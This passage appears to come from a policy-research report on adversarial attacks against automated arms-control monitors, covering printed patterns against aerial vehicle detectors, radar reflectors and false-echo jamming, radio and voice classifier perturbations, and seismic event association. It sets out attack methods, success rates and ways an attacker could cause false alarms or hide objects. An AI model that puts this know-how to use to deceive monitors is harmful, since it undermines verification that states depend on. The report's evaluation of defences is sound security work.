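
Du and colleagues used this approach to hide cars. Their pattern minimises the average, over many photographs and random changes, of

highest vehicle score in the picture + 0.01 × U + 2.5 × R

U measures how far the pattern's colours are from printable ones, and R measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. The random changes included rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction and shifts in brightness and contrast. An attacker who wanted a false alarm would use pictures of bare ground, replace the first term with one that falls as the vehicle score rises, and keep the rest of the method the same.

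The smoothness term R makes the pattern easier to print, and it also strengthens the attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied its weight in digital tests. With no smoothing, the pattern reduced the detector's score by 33%. The reduction was 81% with a weight of 1 and 47% with a weight of 40, which blurred the pattern to nearly one colour.

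A pattern that must work on many vehicles and from many viewpoints is less effective than one made for a single picture. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated pictures, and every pattern made the model miss the vehicle. A single pattern for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded in 58% of the same pictures, and in 42% when they also required printable colours. Du and colleagues got weaker patterns when they included weather among the random changes during optimisation, even when they tested the patterns in simulated weather.

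The trade-off between a pattern's strength and the range of conditions it works in may favour someone who wants to cause a false alarm at a fixed site. Unlike a car, which moves through changing light and backgrounds, a factory roof has one background, and a satellite's orbit is predictable. The attacker could therefore optimise the pattern for a narrower range of conditions and lose less of its strength. They would still need the model or a good substitute, and would have to guess the haze, the shadows and the exact angle on the day.

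### How many pixels a pattern gets

Random changes during optimisation cannot restore detail that the camera never records. Shrestha and colleagues express the loss as a ratio:

ρ = R × g / s

In this formula, R is the number of coloured squares along one side of the pattern, g is the ground sample distance and s is the pattern's width in metres. ρ is the number of squares that fall inside one image pixel, measured along one side. Their pattern had 256 squares across 2 metres and their simulated drone camera had a ground sample distance of 0.056 m, so ρ was about 7 and the camera averaged about seven by seven squares into each pixel. For a satellite image at 0.3 m, ρ would be about 38. The pattern would then be roughly seven pixels wide, leaving the attacker fewer than 50 pixels to control.

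| Ground sample distance | Pixels across a 2 m pattern | Width needed for 50 pixels | Width needed for 160 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 m (low drone) | 36 | 2.8 m | 9 m |
| 0.15 m (aircraft) | 13 | 7.5 m | 24 m |
| 0.30 m (sharp satellite image) | 7 | 15 m | 48 m |
| 0.50 m (coarser satellite image) | 4 | 25 m | 80 m |

The fifty-pixel figure is illustrative, and none of these trials established a minimum. The last column uses the smaller of the two patterns that RAND's team optimised, which was 160 pixels wide. At satellite resolution it would cover 48 metres, about the width of an American football field. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to print or paint patterns at least the size of football fields.

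They conclude that the method could only protect large, stationary objects, so it would not suit hiding a lorry. This limit matters less to a state that wants to trigger a false alarm about its own site, because it has roofs and car parks of the right size and doesn't need to move the pattern. A rival would have to lay a 15-metre sheet on another state's territory unnoticed, which seems very unlikely to succeed.

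### Trials that tried to hide cars

Du and colleagues ran the best-known field test. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on overhead photographs of cars. With full knowledge of the detector, they then optimised the patterns on hundreds of photographs of the two places where they would later test them. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

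In the street, the roof sheets cut the detector's average score for two cars by 66% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The strips cut it by 57% for one car and 25% for the other. In the car park, the roof sheets cut the scores of three cars by 79%, 49% and 25%. In the examples Du and colleagues illustrate, scores of about 0.9 or more fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Scores that low would hide a car from a detector with a threshold of 0.5, but not from one with a threshold of 0.2.

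Du and colleagues' field test compared the treated cars only with bare cars. Their digital test also included sheets with a random pattern, which cut scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. Two of the three car-park results in the field test, 49% and 25%, are no larger than the digital effect of random patterns, so some of the drop outdoors may come simply from covering part of a car.

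Woo and Lee's paper reports new digital experiments, but all eleven of its field results and its number of video frames match those of Du and colleagues, whom the table caption cites, so the two papers together amount to one field trial. Woo and Lee give a plausible reason why the strips ranked first in digital tests but second outdoors. The strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, whereas the roof sheet moves with the car. A pattern meant to make a detector report a car on bare ground would not have this alignment problem.

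Random patterns also lowered accuracy in Woo and Lee's digital tests. The detector's average precision, a measure of accuracy, was 56% on untouched pictures, 20% with a random pattern on the roof, and 6% with the optimised one. They attribute the drop mainly to the optimisation, but by this measure the random pattern alone produced about 70% of it.

Lian, Wang and colleagues also hid objects by altering the ground around them. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (2023), they report that patterns designed to fool one detector also work well against others. *CBA* (2023), a related paper on background patterns, called physical attacks on aerial detection "somewhat scarce".

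Shrestha and colleagues made the most careful comparison, testing every simulated attack against an ordinary decal of the same size. Their optimised decals made four object detectors lose 3% to 7% of the vehicles, while the ordinary decal made them lose 1% to 5%. For these detectors, optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points. It worked far better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects.

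They then printed the decals, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match a low drone. In 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, the detector found the vehicle every time. When an experiment gives no successes in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21 this gives 13.3%. The simulation predicted 12.1%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the decals failed outdoors or merely had a low success rate to begin with. The limit is also optimistic, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts once, the same formula gives about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues rightly warn against citing their limit as a result about full-size vehicles outdoors.

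### False detections in RAND's desert trial

Hartnett and colleagues appear to describe the same trial as Zhang and colleagues, but in more technical detail. Their attacker has a wider aim, to cause either false positives or false negatives. They optimised patterns against four versions of Faster R-CNN, another common object detector. One was the standard model, and the other three were trained further on satellite images with 60 types of object, aerial photographs of cars, and drone pictures of a single Humvee (a US military vehicle), respectively.

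Their method changes the pattern to increase the detector's total error, not to hide any particular object. In practice, this mostly made the detector report objects that weren't there. When the team inserted the patterns digitally, the detectors drew many false boxes inside the pattern and sometimes outside it. In some images, they also stopped detecting real objects elsewhere in the picture.

The Humvee detector gives the clearest measurement. Average precision falls when a detector reports objects that aren't there, while average recall falls only when it misses or misplaces real ones. The smaller pattern cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.14 but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.74. A random pattern of the same size left both almost unchanged. The detector was still finding the real Humvee but ranking false detections above it, and because it recognised only Humvees, each of those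 was a false Humvee. On the aerial photographs of cars, the larger pattern brought both measures to about zero, so there it hid cars as well.

Hartnett and colleagues attached printed patterns to a Jeep and laid them on the ground along its route. The largest sheets were 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide. A drone filmed 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The team found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended. The detectors drew no false boxes on the patterns and still found the Jeep.

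Zhang and colleagues report that at about 100 feet (30 metres) the patterns made two of the detectors register the Jeep as two objects, and that the effect vanished above that height. The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance, since splitting a Jeep in two doesn't hide it. But the split would matter to a monitor that counts vehicles against a treaty limit, because it would add a vehicle that does not exist.

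To check for a mistake, the team photographed the printed patterns up close with a phone. The detector trained on satellite images reported many objects inside the patterns and none on a blank white wall, so false detections can survive printing and close-range photography. The false detections disappeared again when the team photographed the Jeep by phone with several patterns attached. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that differences in scale and lighting were the cause.

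Scale is the more likely cause. In a digital test, shrinking either the pattern or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. The mismatch was much larger for the printed patterns, since one optimised to cover 48 metres of a satellite image was printed at 1.2 metres, about one-fortieth of that size. The team optimised one pattern over random changes of scale, but only between half and double size, and saw no improvement.

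So the trial is good evidence that small patterns fail from 122 metres. The team did not build a 48-metre pattern, so the trial is much weaker evidence about how one would perform under a satellite. Hartnett and colleagues used only one to eight hours of computing time to train each detector, and tried only one kind of attack. They say other attacks might work, though they suspect that even far greater resources would not produce a pattern that works under a wide range of conditions.

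Zhang and colleagues suggest exploiting this sensitivity by running detectors on the same image at several scales and combining the results. This looks like a sound defense against hiding vehicles, because a vehicle that vanishes at one scale will probably reappear at another. How well it works against patterns that make a detector report a vehicle that isn't there depends on how the monitor combines the results. If a detection at any one scale raises an alarm, the attacker has more chances to cause a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues also propose sending inconsistent results to a human reviewer, which would help an attacker who wants to waste reviewers' time.

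### One false alarm against a year of hiding

Counting a satellite's looks at a site, like counting frames of video, suggests that inventing is easier than hiding, because one false detection may be enough to start an inquiry. Suppose a pattern produces a false vehicle in only 1% of images, and a satellite takes one image a day. If the images are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

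1 − 0.99^365 = 97%

If a site is photographed once a day and each image is an independent trial, a vehicle that escapes detection in 99% of images has about a 3% chance of going unseen for a year. Under the same assumptions, a pattern that triggers a false detection in only 1% of images has about a 97% chance of causing at least one false alarm. An attacker can therefore cause a false alarm with a success rate per image that would be far too low to hide a vehicle.

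Daily images are a generous assumption. If the IAEA spread its roughly 2,800 purchased images a year evenly over 200 sites, each site would get 14, and the attacker would have a 13% chance of causing a false alarm at a given site. The attacker's alarm also has to stand out from the accidental ones. At the lowest threshold in the earlier invented example, there would be about 11 accidental alarms in 365 images. The attacker would add three or four, which an analyst would dismiss along with the rest. At the strictest threshold, with about one accidental alarm every five or six years, the attacker's alarm would stand out, but a pattern would be less likely to reach that threshold.

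The bigger weakness is the assumption that the looks are independent. The attacker prints the pattern once, so any error in its colour or size is there every day. The classifier also stays the same, and the satellite returns at similar angles. A pattern that fails today because it is only seven pixels wide will fail tomorrow too. The field results are consistent with this. RAND's patterns failed in every frame of 22 sequences, and the car-park sheets of Du and colleagues worked well on one car and poorly on another. Shrestha and colleagues compute their statistical ranges over vehicles rather than pictures, because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent observations.

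If a pattern's results were perfectly correlated from day to day, a 1% success rate would mean that one pattern in a hundred works every day and the other 99 never work. The chance of a false alarm in a year would then be 1%, rather than the 97% expected if each day were independent. Perfect correlation would help someone using a pattern to hide, because a pattern that worked once would work all year. The actual correlation is somewhere between none and perfect, but nobody in these trials filmed a pattern for long enough to estimate it.

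A monitor can also change the odds of a false alarm by requiring repeated detections in the same place. This persistence rule delays an alarm by fractions of a second on video, but by days when the monitor has to compare successive satellite passes. The table gives the results of requiring two detections in a row.

| Assumption and rule | Invented object, detected in 1% of looks: chance of an alarm in 365 looks | Real object, hidden in 99% of looks: chance of no alarm in 365 looks |
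|---|---|---|
| Independent looks, one detection is enough | 97% | 3% |
| Independent looks, two in a row needed | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| Perfectly correlated looks, either rule | 1% | 99% |

The two columns always add up to 100% because the detector behaves the same way in both cases and only the truth on the ground differs. Any rule that requires more evidence before an alarm therefore protects a compliant state from patterns that fool the detector only some of the time, but it raises a cheating state's chance of escaping detection by the same amount. Such a rule also misses real objects that are present for only one pass, such as a lorry that loads overnight and leaves. It doesn't stop false alarms from a pattern that fools the detector every time, but that pattern stays in the same place, so an analyst who has looked at it once can tell the software to ignore it.

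An attacker can avoid this correlation by using many different patterns. If each has an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred of them give a 63% chance that at least one works. A state with many roofs could do this, but the patterns would look odd to analysts, and the state would not learn which one had worked until an inspector asked about it.

The arithmetic also assumes that hiding and inventing are equally hard in a single look. The digital evidence on this is mixed. RAND's patterns readily produced false objects, even though the team had not specifically aimed for them. But a hiding pattern has the advantage of covering part of the vehicle, which helps even when the pattern is random, and an inventing pattern on bare ground has no such advantage. In a minor test, Shrestha and colleagues optimised a decal to push every pixel of a simulated picture towards any wrong label. It hid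 nothing, and the share of background that the model labelled as vehicle rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The effect is real but small, and the decal was not designed to invent vehicles.

The counting argument shows that a pattern meant to create a false detection needs a much lower success rate per look than one meant to hide a real object, provided that looks vary and a single alarm matters. It can't show that a printed pattern achieves even that lower rate from orbit, and at 0.3 metres per pixel only very large patterns have much of a chance.

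### Comparison with an ordinary decoy

Hartnett and colleagues propose a sensible test for any physical attack of this kind: it should beat cheap alternatives. A patterned sticker might make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, but so would a bag over the sign. For false alarms, the alternative is a decoy, such as a dummy vehicle or a printed picture of a vehicle. They saw no need to run the comparison because their patterns performed so badly.

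At satellite resolution, a decoy can be much smaller than an adversarial pattern. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 15 by 6 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel, or 90 in total, and a full-size picture of a car covers the same number. An adversarial pattern 15 metres wide covers about 2,500 pixels and at best produces the same detection. The picture resembles the cars that the detector learned to recognise in training, so the decoy needs no optimisation or knowledge of the model. Resizing the image does not particularly weaken the decoy, and retraining the detector to ignore it would risk teaching the detector to ignore real cars.

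The decoy also passes the second stage of the monitor, since an analyst who opens the image sees a vehicle. With the pattern, the analyst sees a large, strangely coloured sheet, which is hard to mistake for a missile launcher and invites questions of its own. Someone who wants to frame a state would choose the decoy every time, if they could get one onto the site. (A flat picture may not fool other kinds of sensor, and neither would a flat pattern.)

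An attacker who wants to flood the reviewers with false alarms also has little reason to prefer optimised patterns. Zhang and colleagues expect a mass of decoys to tie up analysts until the defender gives up on the software, but a hundred printed pictures of lorries would do that at least as well as a hundred optimised patterns that may not work.

A monitored state that wants to discredit the software is the one remaining attacker with a reason to prefer a pattern to a decoy. If the classifier reports a missile launcher on a roof where people see only coloured squares, the software looks incompetent, whereas a decoy would fool people too and make the state look deceptive. The state would have to explain the squares, and the alarm would have to become public, but the state could truthfully say that it never put anything resembling a weapon on the roof.

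## Radar images and intercepted radio signals

Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, but they don't register colour, so the printed patterns in the camera trials would have almost no effect on them. To make a missile launcher appear in a radar image, an attacker has to send extra radio energy to the satellite, either by reflecting its pulses or by transmitting.

### How a radar image forms

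Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, describe how a radar image is made. An aircraft or satellite flies along a straight track and sends out a series of identical chirps, which are radio pulses whose frequency rises steadily. The receiver records the echoes in a table, with one row per pulse and one column per instant after the pulse, and software turns the table into a picture.

The distance r to an object comes from the delay τ of its echo. The wave travels there and back at the speed of light c, so

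r = c × τ / 2

If the chirp sweeps through a range of frequencies B, the software can separate objects whose distances from the radar differ by at least c / 2B, where c is the speed of light. The radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulate sweeps 591 MHz, so the minimum difference is about 25 cm.

The software finds an object's position along the radar's flight path by comparing the echoes of successive pulses. As the radar flies past, its distance to the object changes slightly, which shifts the echo's phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. Each spot on the ground produces its own sequence of phases. For every pixel, the software corrects the echoes for the sequence expected from the matching spot on the ground, then adds them up. Echoes from that spot reinforce each other, and echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel.

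A pixel's brightness shows how much energy came back from one spot. Vehicles and buildings look bright because they have smooth surfaces and many right angles. Radar-absorbing paint could in principle hide a vehicle by reducing this energy, although Zhang and colleagues at RAND consider it too costly for objects on the ground. To make a vehicle appear on a dark car park, someone has to add energy.

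Radar images are also hard for people to read. Lemeire and colleagues point out that the other side therefore probably relies on software, so an attacker has less need to be subtle. Analysts provide less protection against adversarial patterns in radar images than in photographs, because judging a cluster of bright spots takes special training.

### RAND's corner reflectors

The cheapest way to add energy is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet like the inside corner of a box. A pulse that enters it bounces between the plates and returns in the direction it came from. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot (0.3 metres) wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, the same as a metal sphere about 25 metres across. Small size is therefore less of an obstacle than for the printed patterns.

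Zhang and colleagues trained an object detector to find ten types of military vehicle in scenes made by pasting public radar pictures of vehicles onto larger backgrounds. They then simulated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the images digitally.

| Position of the reflectors | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| On the centre of the vehicles | 32% |
| At random places in the scene | 57% |
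| On the centre of the vehicles, after retraining the detector | 56% |

Mean average precision counts a detection as correct only if both the box and the vehicle type are right. The drop to 32% is evidence about hiding vehicles, because the detector missed or misnamed ones that were there.

The random placement came closest to testing whether the detector reports vehicles that don't exist, because a reflector on bare ground makes a bright spot where there is no vehicle. Suppose a detector finds all three vehicles in a scene but also reports two that don't exist. Average precision ranks the five reports from highest to lowest score, takes the share of reports so far that are real at each real vehicle, and averages those shares. If the false reports have the lowest scores, the shares are 1, 1 and 1, and average precision is 100%. If they have the highest scores, the shares are 1/3, 2/4 and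 3/5, and average precision is 48%.

The unchanged 57% therefore suggests that lone reflectors seldom caused high-confidence false detections of vehicles. They may still have caused low-confidence ones, which would rank below the real vehicles and so not change the figure, but would trigger a monitor with a low alarm threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also searched a few images for the positions of three reflectors that would most increase the detector's error. The best positions clustered around a single vehicle. A detector's training error normally includes false reports, so the search could have favoured empty ground if reflectors there easily produced false vehicles. The result is only weak evidence that they do not, because the search covered few images and only three reflectors.

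Retraining restored the detector's ability to find vehicles under reflectors, but it may also cause false alarms. If every reflector in the new training images sat on a vehicle, the detector could learn to treat reflectors as a sign of vehicles, and might then report a vehicle where there is only a reflector on bare ground. The 56% figure doesn't measure this. A monitor's developers could guard against it by including lone reflectors among the training examples of ordinary ground.

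### Reflectors placed to mislead a classifier

*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) describes how an attacker who can't edit a radar image can still place a few reflecting objects near a vehicle. The aim is to hide the vehicle by stopping the classifier from recognising it.

Lemeire and colleagues simulated the same kind of attack in more physical detail. They calculated how radar waves bounce inside each reflector, passed the result through the image-forming steps, and added it to real radar images of ten types of military vehicle. An optimiser chose each reflector's position and orientation. The classifier correctly identified 99.6% of unaltered test images. The table shows how often it misidentified vehicles it had previously got right.

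| Reflectors | What the attacker knows of the radar's viewing angle | Vehicles misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, optimised | The angle to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, optimised | The exact angle | Up to 99.2% |

The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% shows that the attack exploits the classifier rather than just cluttering the image. The last row overstates the attack's effectiveness, because Lemeire and colleagues tested each reflector on the same image they had used to place it. Still, someone expecting a satellite would know the viewing angle better than someone expecting an aircraft.

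All these results concern real vehicles that were misidentified. Such an error would be a missed detection if the vehicle belonged to a banned type, and a false alarm if a permitted vehicle were identified as a banned type. As with other untargeted attacks, the success rate overstates the risk of false alarms.

Nobody has confirmed these results with a real radar. Lemeire and colleagues, in a text revised in October 2026, write that the literature contains no validated physical flight test and that every evaluation remains a simulation. Their model omits both shadows and waves that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and it assumes that the attacker positions each reflector precisely.

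The simulation also approximates the image of a scene containing reflectors as the image of the scene plus the image of the reflectors. A vehicle can itself be modelled as a set of reflecting points, so a group of reflectors with similar spacing on bare ground might pass for a vehicle. Neither Lemeire and colleagues nor the RAND team tested such a decoy.

### False detections by a ship detector

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) do report false detections from a digital attack on radar images, in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*. They had full knowledge of a ship detector and subtracted an optimised pattern from the part of each image that contained a ship. In 100 test images, the share of ships the detector missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false detections rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image. An older method that pasted a pattern at a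 random place in the image resulted in 0.668 false detections per image.

These figures show that a pattern in a radar image can make a detector both miss ships and report nonexistent ones. They don't show how often the detector would report a ship on empty sea, because the attack placed its pattern on real ships. Some of the false detections may be misplaced boxes around those ships, which would increase a ship count but not cause an alarm over empty sea.

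Zhang, Qin and Wang suggest producing the pattern with a jamming transmitter but have not built one. Darkening a pixel this way is difficult because the transmitted wave must arrive out of step with the real echo to cancel it. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an error of about 2.5 mm in the wave's path length leaves half of the echo's amplitude. Adding a bright target to an empty scene avoids this difficulty because there is no echo to cancel.

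### False echoes deceive the radar itself

Military jammers already add false targets to radar images. As *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023) explains, they often use a digital radio frequency memory, a device that records a radar's pulse, alters it and sends it back. The forged signal is basically the same as a real target's echo.

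The alteration can be a delay, which makes the target look farther away, or a shift in frequency. Because a chirp's frequency rises steadily, the receiver can't easily tell a copy with a shifted frequency from one that arrived at a different time. If the chirp's frequency rises at a rate K, a shift of Δf moves the apparent target by

Δr = c × Δf / 2K

Lemeire and colleagues simulate a radar that sweeps its 591 MHz in 5 microseconds, so a frequency shift of 1 MHz makes the target appear to move by about 1.3 metres. *Photonic chip-based Reconfigurable Radar Compound Jamming Signal Generator* (2025) describes an experiment in which multiplying an intercepted pulse by a signal made of several tones produced ten false targets around the real one. The tones' frequencies and strengths set the false targets' positions and brightness. The false targets lay symmetrically on either side of the real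 one, which a careful analyst might notice.

That experiment produced false targets at different distances, but not a radar image. A false target in a SAR image also needs the right sequence of phases over the whole series of pulses. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) cites studies with methods for adding stationary and moving false targets to SAR images and for forging large scenes in satellite radar images.

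In these attacks, the false target is in the image before any classifier processes it. Even a perfect classifier or a trained analyst would report it, so making the classifier more robust would not prevent the alarm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an adversary with such a transmitter has no reason to use noise that fools only software. They did not test such a transmitter, and they note that these methods require very accurate tracking of the radar.

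Defences therefore have to be built into the radar, for example by varying the pulses so that a recorded copy no longer matches what the receiver expects. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR* proposes jointly choosing the starting phase of the transmitted pulses and the filter that processes the echoes, to suppress forged targets while keeping the image sharp.

False radar echoes work better than any adversarial pattern for framing a state, because the result convinces people and the attacker may not have to enter the site.

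### How software recognises a radio signal

A monitor could intercept radio signals to look for a military radio or a drone at a site that a state has declared inactive. The receiver stores the signal as pairs of numbers, each giving the wave's strength and phase at one instant. Some classifiers use these numbers to recognise the modulation, the way a transmitter varies a wave to carry information. Others try to recognise an individual transmitter from small imperfections in its hardware, known as its fingerprint.

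The modulation classifier in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) takes 1,024 pairs of numbers and chooses among 24 modulation types. It was right 82.5% of the time with little noise, but only 51.2% of the time when the noise was as strong as the signal.

An attacker who transmits a perturbation δ alongside a real signal x can't control exactly what the receiver gets, which is

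y = h₁x + h₂δ + noise

Here h₁ and h₂ stand for the channel, meaning everything that weakens, delays and rotates the phase of each signal on its way to the antenna. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, 2020) observed that earlier attacks had ignored h₂. Yet at 5 GHz, where the wavelength is 6 cm, moving the attacker's antenna 3 cm farther from the receiver reverses the perturbation's sign, so a change designed to raise a score may lower it.

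An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it, but *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) finds that a perturbation corrected for one receiver affects only that receiver. The paper also presents a single perturbation that affects several receivers. A monitored state would rarely know the exact position of a hidden or moving receiver, so it would probably need a perturbation that works for any phase.

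### What the over-the-air experiments achieved

Sandler and colleagues built such a perturbation by rotating their training signals by random angles at each step of the optimisation, which they found crucial. They sent the altered signals between two radios 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart. Over that range the signal weakened about fifteenfold, but the classifier's accuracy changed by less than 1% for both clean and altered signals. Random noise of the same strength as the perturbation had little effect. The attack was only moderately weaker when a separate, unsynchronised transmitter sent the perturbation. However, a cable linked the two radios' clocks, so the test left out the frequency drift that an attack on a real monitor would face.

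In the experiment, the classifier mislabels real signals, which is meant to keep them from attracting interception or jamming. To cause a false alarm, an attacker would need the classifier to assign one particular label, and the method was much weaker at this. The reusable perturbations pushed the classifier towards a few signal types, regardless of which type the attacker wanted. Perturbations tailored to each signal worked better, but computing them takes too long for live transmissions.

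*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger results for a hiding attack. The detectors turn radio signals into pictures of frequency against time and search the pictures for drones. A transmitter repeated a short waveform designed to have a tenth of the power of the drone's own signal. Three of the five detectors missed the target drone at least 99% of the time at 3, 5 and 7 metres. A fourth did so at 5 and 7 metres but missed it 71.5% of the time at 3 metres. The fifth missed it 87.5% to 90.7% of the time. Without the attack, the miss rates were below 10%.

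The drones were idling in an office, and the published over-the-air results cover only one drone model. The experiment also provides no evidence about false alarms, because false detections were deliberately excluded from the optimisation.

### A false drone from a switched-on controller

An attacker may not need a perturbation to create a false radio detection. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, trained a detector to distinguish a drone in contact with its remote controller from ordinary background signals. It correctly classified 59 of 60 scans with a linked drone and all 20 background scans. When they switched on the controllers but left the drones off, the detector reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans, although the paper's breakdown by drone model adds up to only 27.

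The detector reported drones that were not there, even though nobody had optimised anything to fool it. A person with a remote control could cause these false detections, at least against this detector, which the team tested indoors at about 2 metres. Its 99.2% accuracy on linked drones and background signals did not reveal the problem, because neither group included a controller on its own.

Upadhyay and colleagues then added controller-only scans to the training data and set a stricter rule for confirming a drone. The rule cut false confirmations from 35% to 5%, but it also cut correct ones from 90% to 40% and left 42% of all scans undecided. If a monitor passed undecided scans to analysts, someone could still waste the analysts' time using only controllers. The errors came mostly from one drone model. For the other two, the detector confirmed 97.5% of linked drones and 2.5% of lone controllers,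 with or without the stricter rule.

Fingerprints could help to distinguish a genuine transmitter from an impostor, but attackers can target them too. *SATversary* (2025), which studies fingerprints of satellite transmitters, describes an earlier test with eight radios in which an attacker's radio learned by trial and error to pass as a legitimate one. A monitor that trusted the fingerprint would report a transmitter that was not there. Checks designed for images cannot simply be reused on radio signals, because transmission destroys some of the statistics that they use (*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, 2019).

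### Voices and words

Zhang and colleagues also tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted conversations. They used Mandarin recordings of 100 people and compared an optimised attack with three crude changes to the sound.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised attack (Carlini and Wagner) | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
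| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by just 10% substantially reduced accuracy, and listeners could not hear the difference. The comparison with the optimised attack is a little unfair, because Carlini and Wagner designed that attack to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. It still shows that crude changes can do more damage than optimised ones, though RAND found the crude changes easier to detect afterwards.

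This result concerns speakers who want to avoid recognition, but software that must choose a name from a list outputs a wrong name whenever it fails. If the list had 100 names and the errors were spread evenly, each wrong name would come up for about 0.7% of the slowed recordings. Across thousands of calls, that could add false reports of a wanted person, but the attacker could not choose which person was named.

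An attacker can choose the words that transcription software reports. RAND's team recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered the recording imperceptibly, so that the software transcribed it as "continue forward". This is an invented detection, because the monitor reports words that nobody said. The attack required full knowledge of the software. The team got no usable result over the air, because both the original and altered clips arrived through a cheap radio with too much static for the software to transcribe.

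Later attacks need less knowledge of the target model. RAND's report cites a method called FAKEBOB, which only needs to query a speaker-recognition model and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests. Many tests of this kind take place in quiet rooms, with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. An analyst who played the recording would hear the original sentence and discover that the transcript was false.

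## Seismic and other waveform records of suspected nuclear tests

A forged underground explosion has to look right at many seismic stations at once, whereas an attack on a radio monitor has to work at only one receiver. A real explosion sends waves to stations all over the world, and each wave's arrival time depends on the rock it crossed. The forgery also has to look like an explosion rather than an earthquake, which is a far more common source of such waves.

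### From a tremor to a listed event

A seismometer records ground motion continuously, and software searches the record for arrivals, the moments when a new wave reaches the station. Traditionally, the software divides the signal's average strength over a short window, say one second, by its average over a longer one, say thirty seconds. It marks an arrival whenever the ratio passes a threshold, so a passing lorry can trigger a detection as easily as a distant earthquake.

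The fastest wave from any event is the P wave, which squeezes and stretches the rock along its direction of travel. The slower S wave moves the rock from side to side. If an event happens at place x and time t₀, its P wave should reach station i at

tᵢ = t₀ + T(x, sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the station's position and T is the travel time, which seismologists have tabulated. A P wave takes about six minutes to travel 3,300 km and ten minutes to travel 6,700 km. The software has to find four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), so it needs at least four P arrivals if it has no other measurements. Every further station is a check on the answer.

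Association means deciding which arrivals belong to the same event. The older program for this at the test-ban data centre in Vienna is Global Association. A newer program, NET-VISA, calculates how probable an event is given what every station recorded. Arora, Russell and colleagues explain in a conference abstract that it models how events occur underground, in the ocean and in the air, how their waves travel, and how often each station misses a wave or reports noise as one. It learns these rates from historical data, then searches for the list of events that best explains the arrivals.

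The underlying rule is Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior odds of an event by one factor for each station:

odds after = odds before × product over stations of [P(station's record | event) / P(station's record | no event)]

Suppose a real event of a certain size has a 90% chance of causing an arrival at each of five stations, and noise has a 5% chance of causing one at the right moment. Each station with a matching arrival multiplies the odds that the event is real by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and each station without one multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. These numbers are invented, and the real model is much more detailed.

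| Stations with a matching arrival | Change in the odds | Probability of an event, if it was 1 in 100,000 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | ×0.002 | about 1 in 45 million |
| 3 of 5 | ×65 | 0.06% |
| 4 of 5 | ×11,000 | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | ×1.9 million | 95% |

Forging an arrival at a single station makes the event less probable, because the other four recorded nothing. A forger would do better to imitate a small explosion, which would normally reach only a few stations, so the lack of a signal at the others would be only weak evidence against it. Small tests are also the hardest for the network to detect.

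SIGVISA, a research program, models the recorded waves directly instead of first searching them for arrivals. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that SIGVISA found many more small events than existing systems at the same precision and cut the average location error by a factor of four. To fool SIGVISA, a forged event would need the right wave shapes as well as the right arrival times.

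NET-VISA is the more established of the two, and analysts in Vienna already use its events when they review the automatic list. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023) describes these automatic lists as the first product that would point to a suspicious event. The CTBTO has moved more slowly on neural networks. After the machine learning session at its 2025 conference, *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Chi, 2025) invited researchers to Vienna in May 2026 to explore the subject further.

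### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

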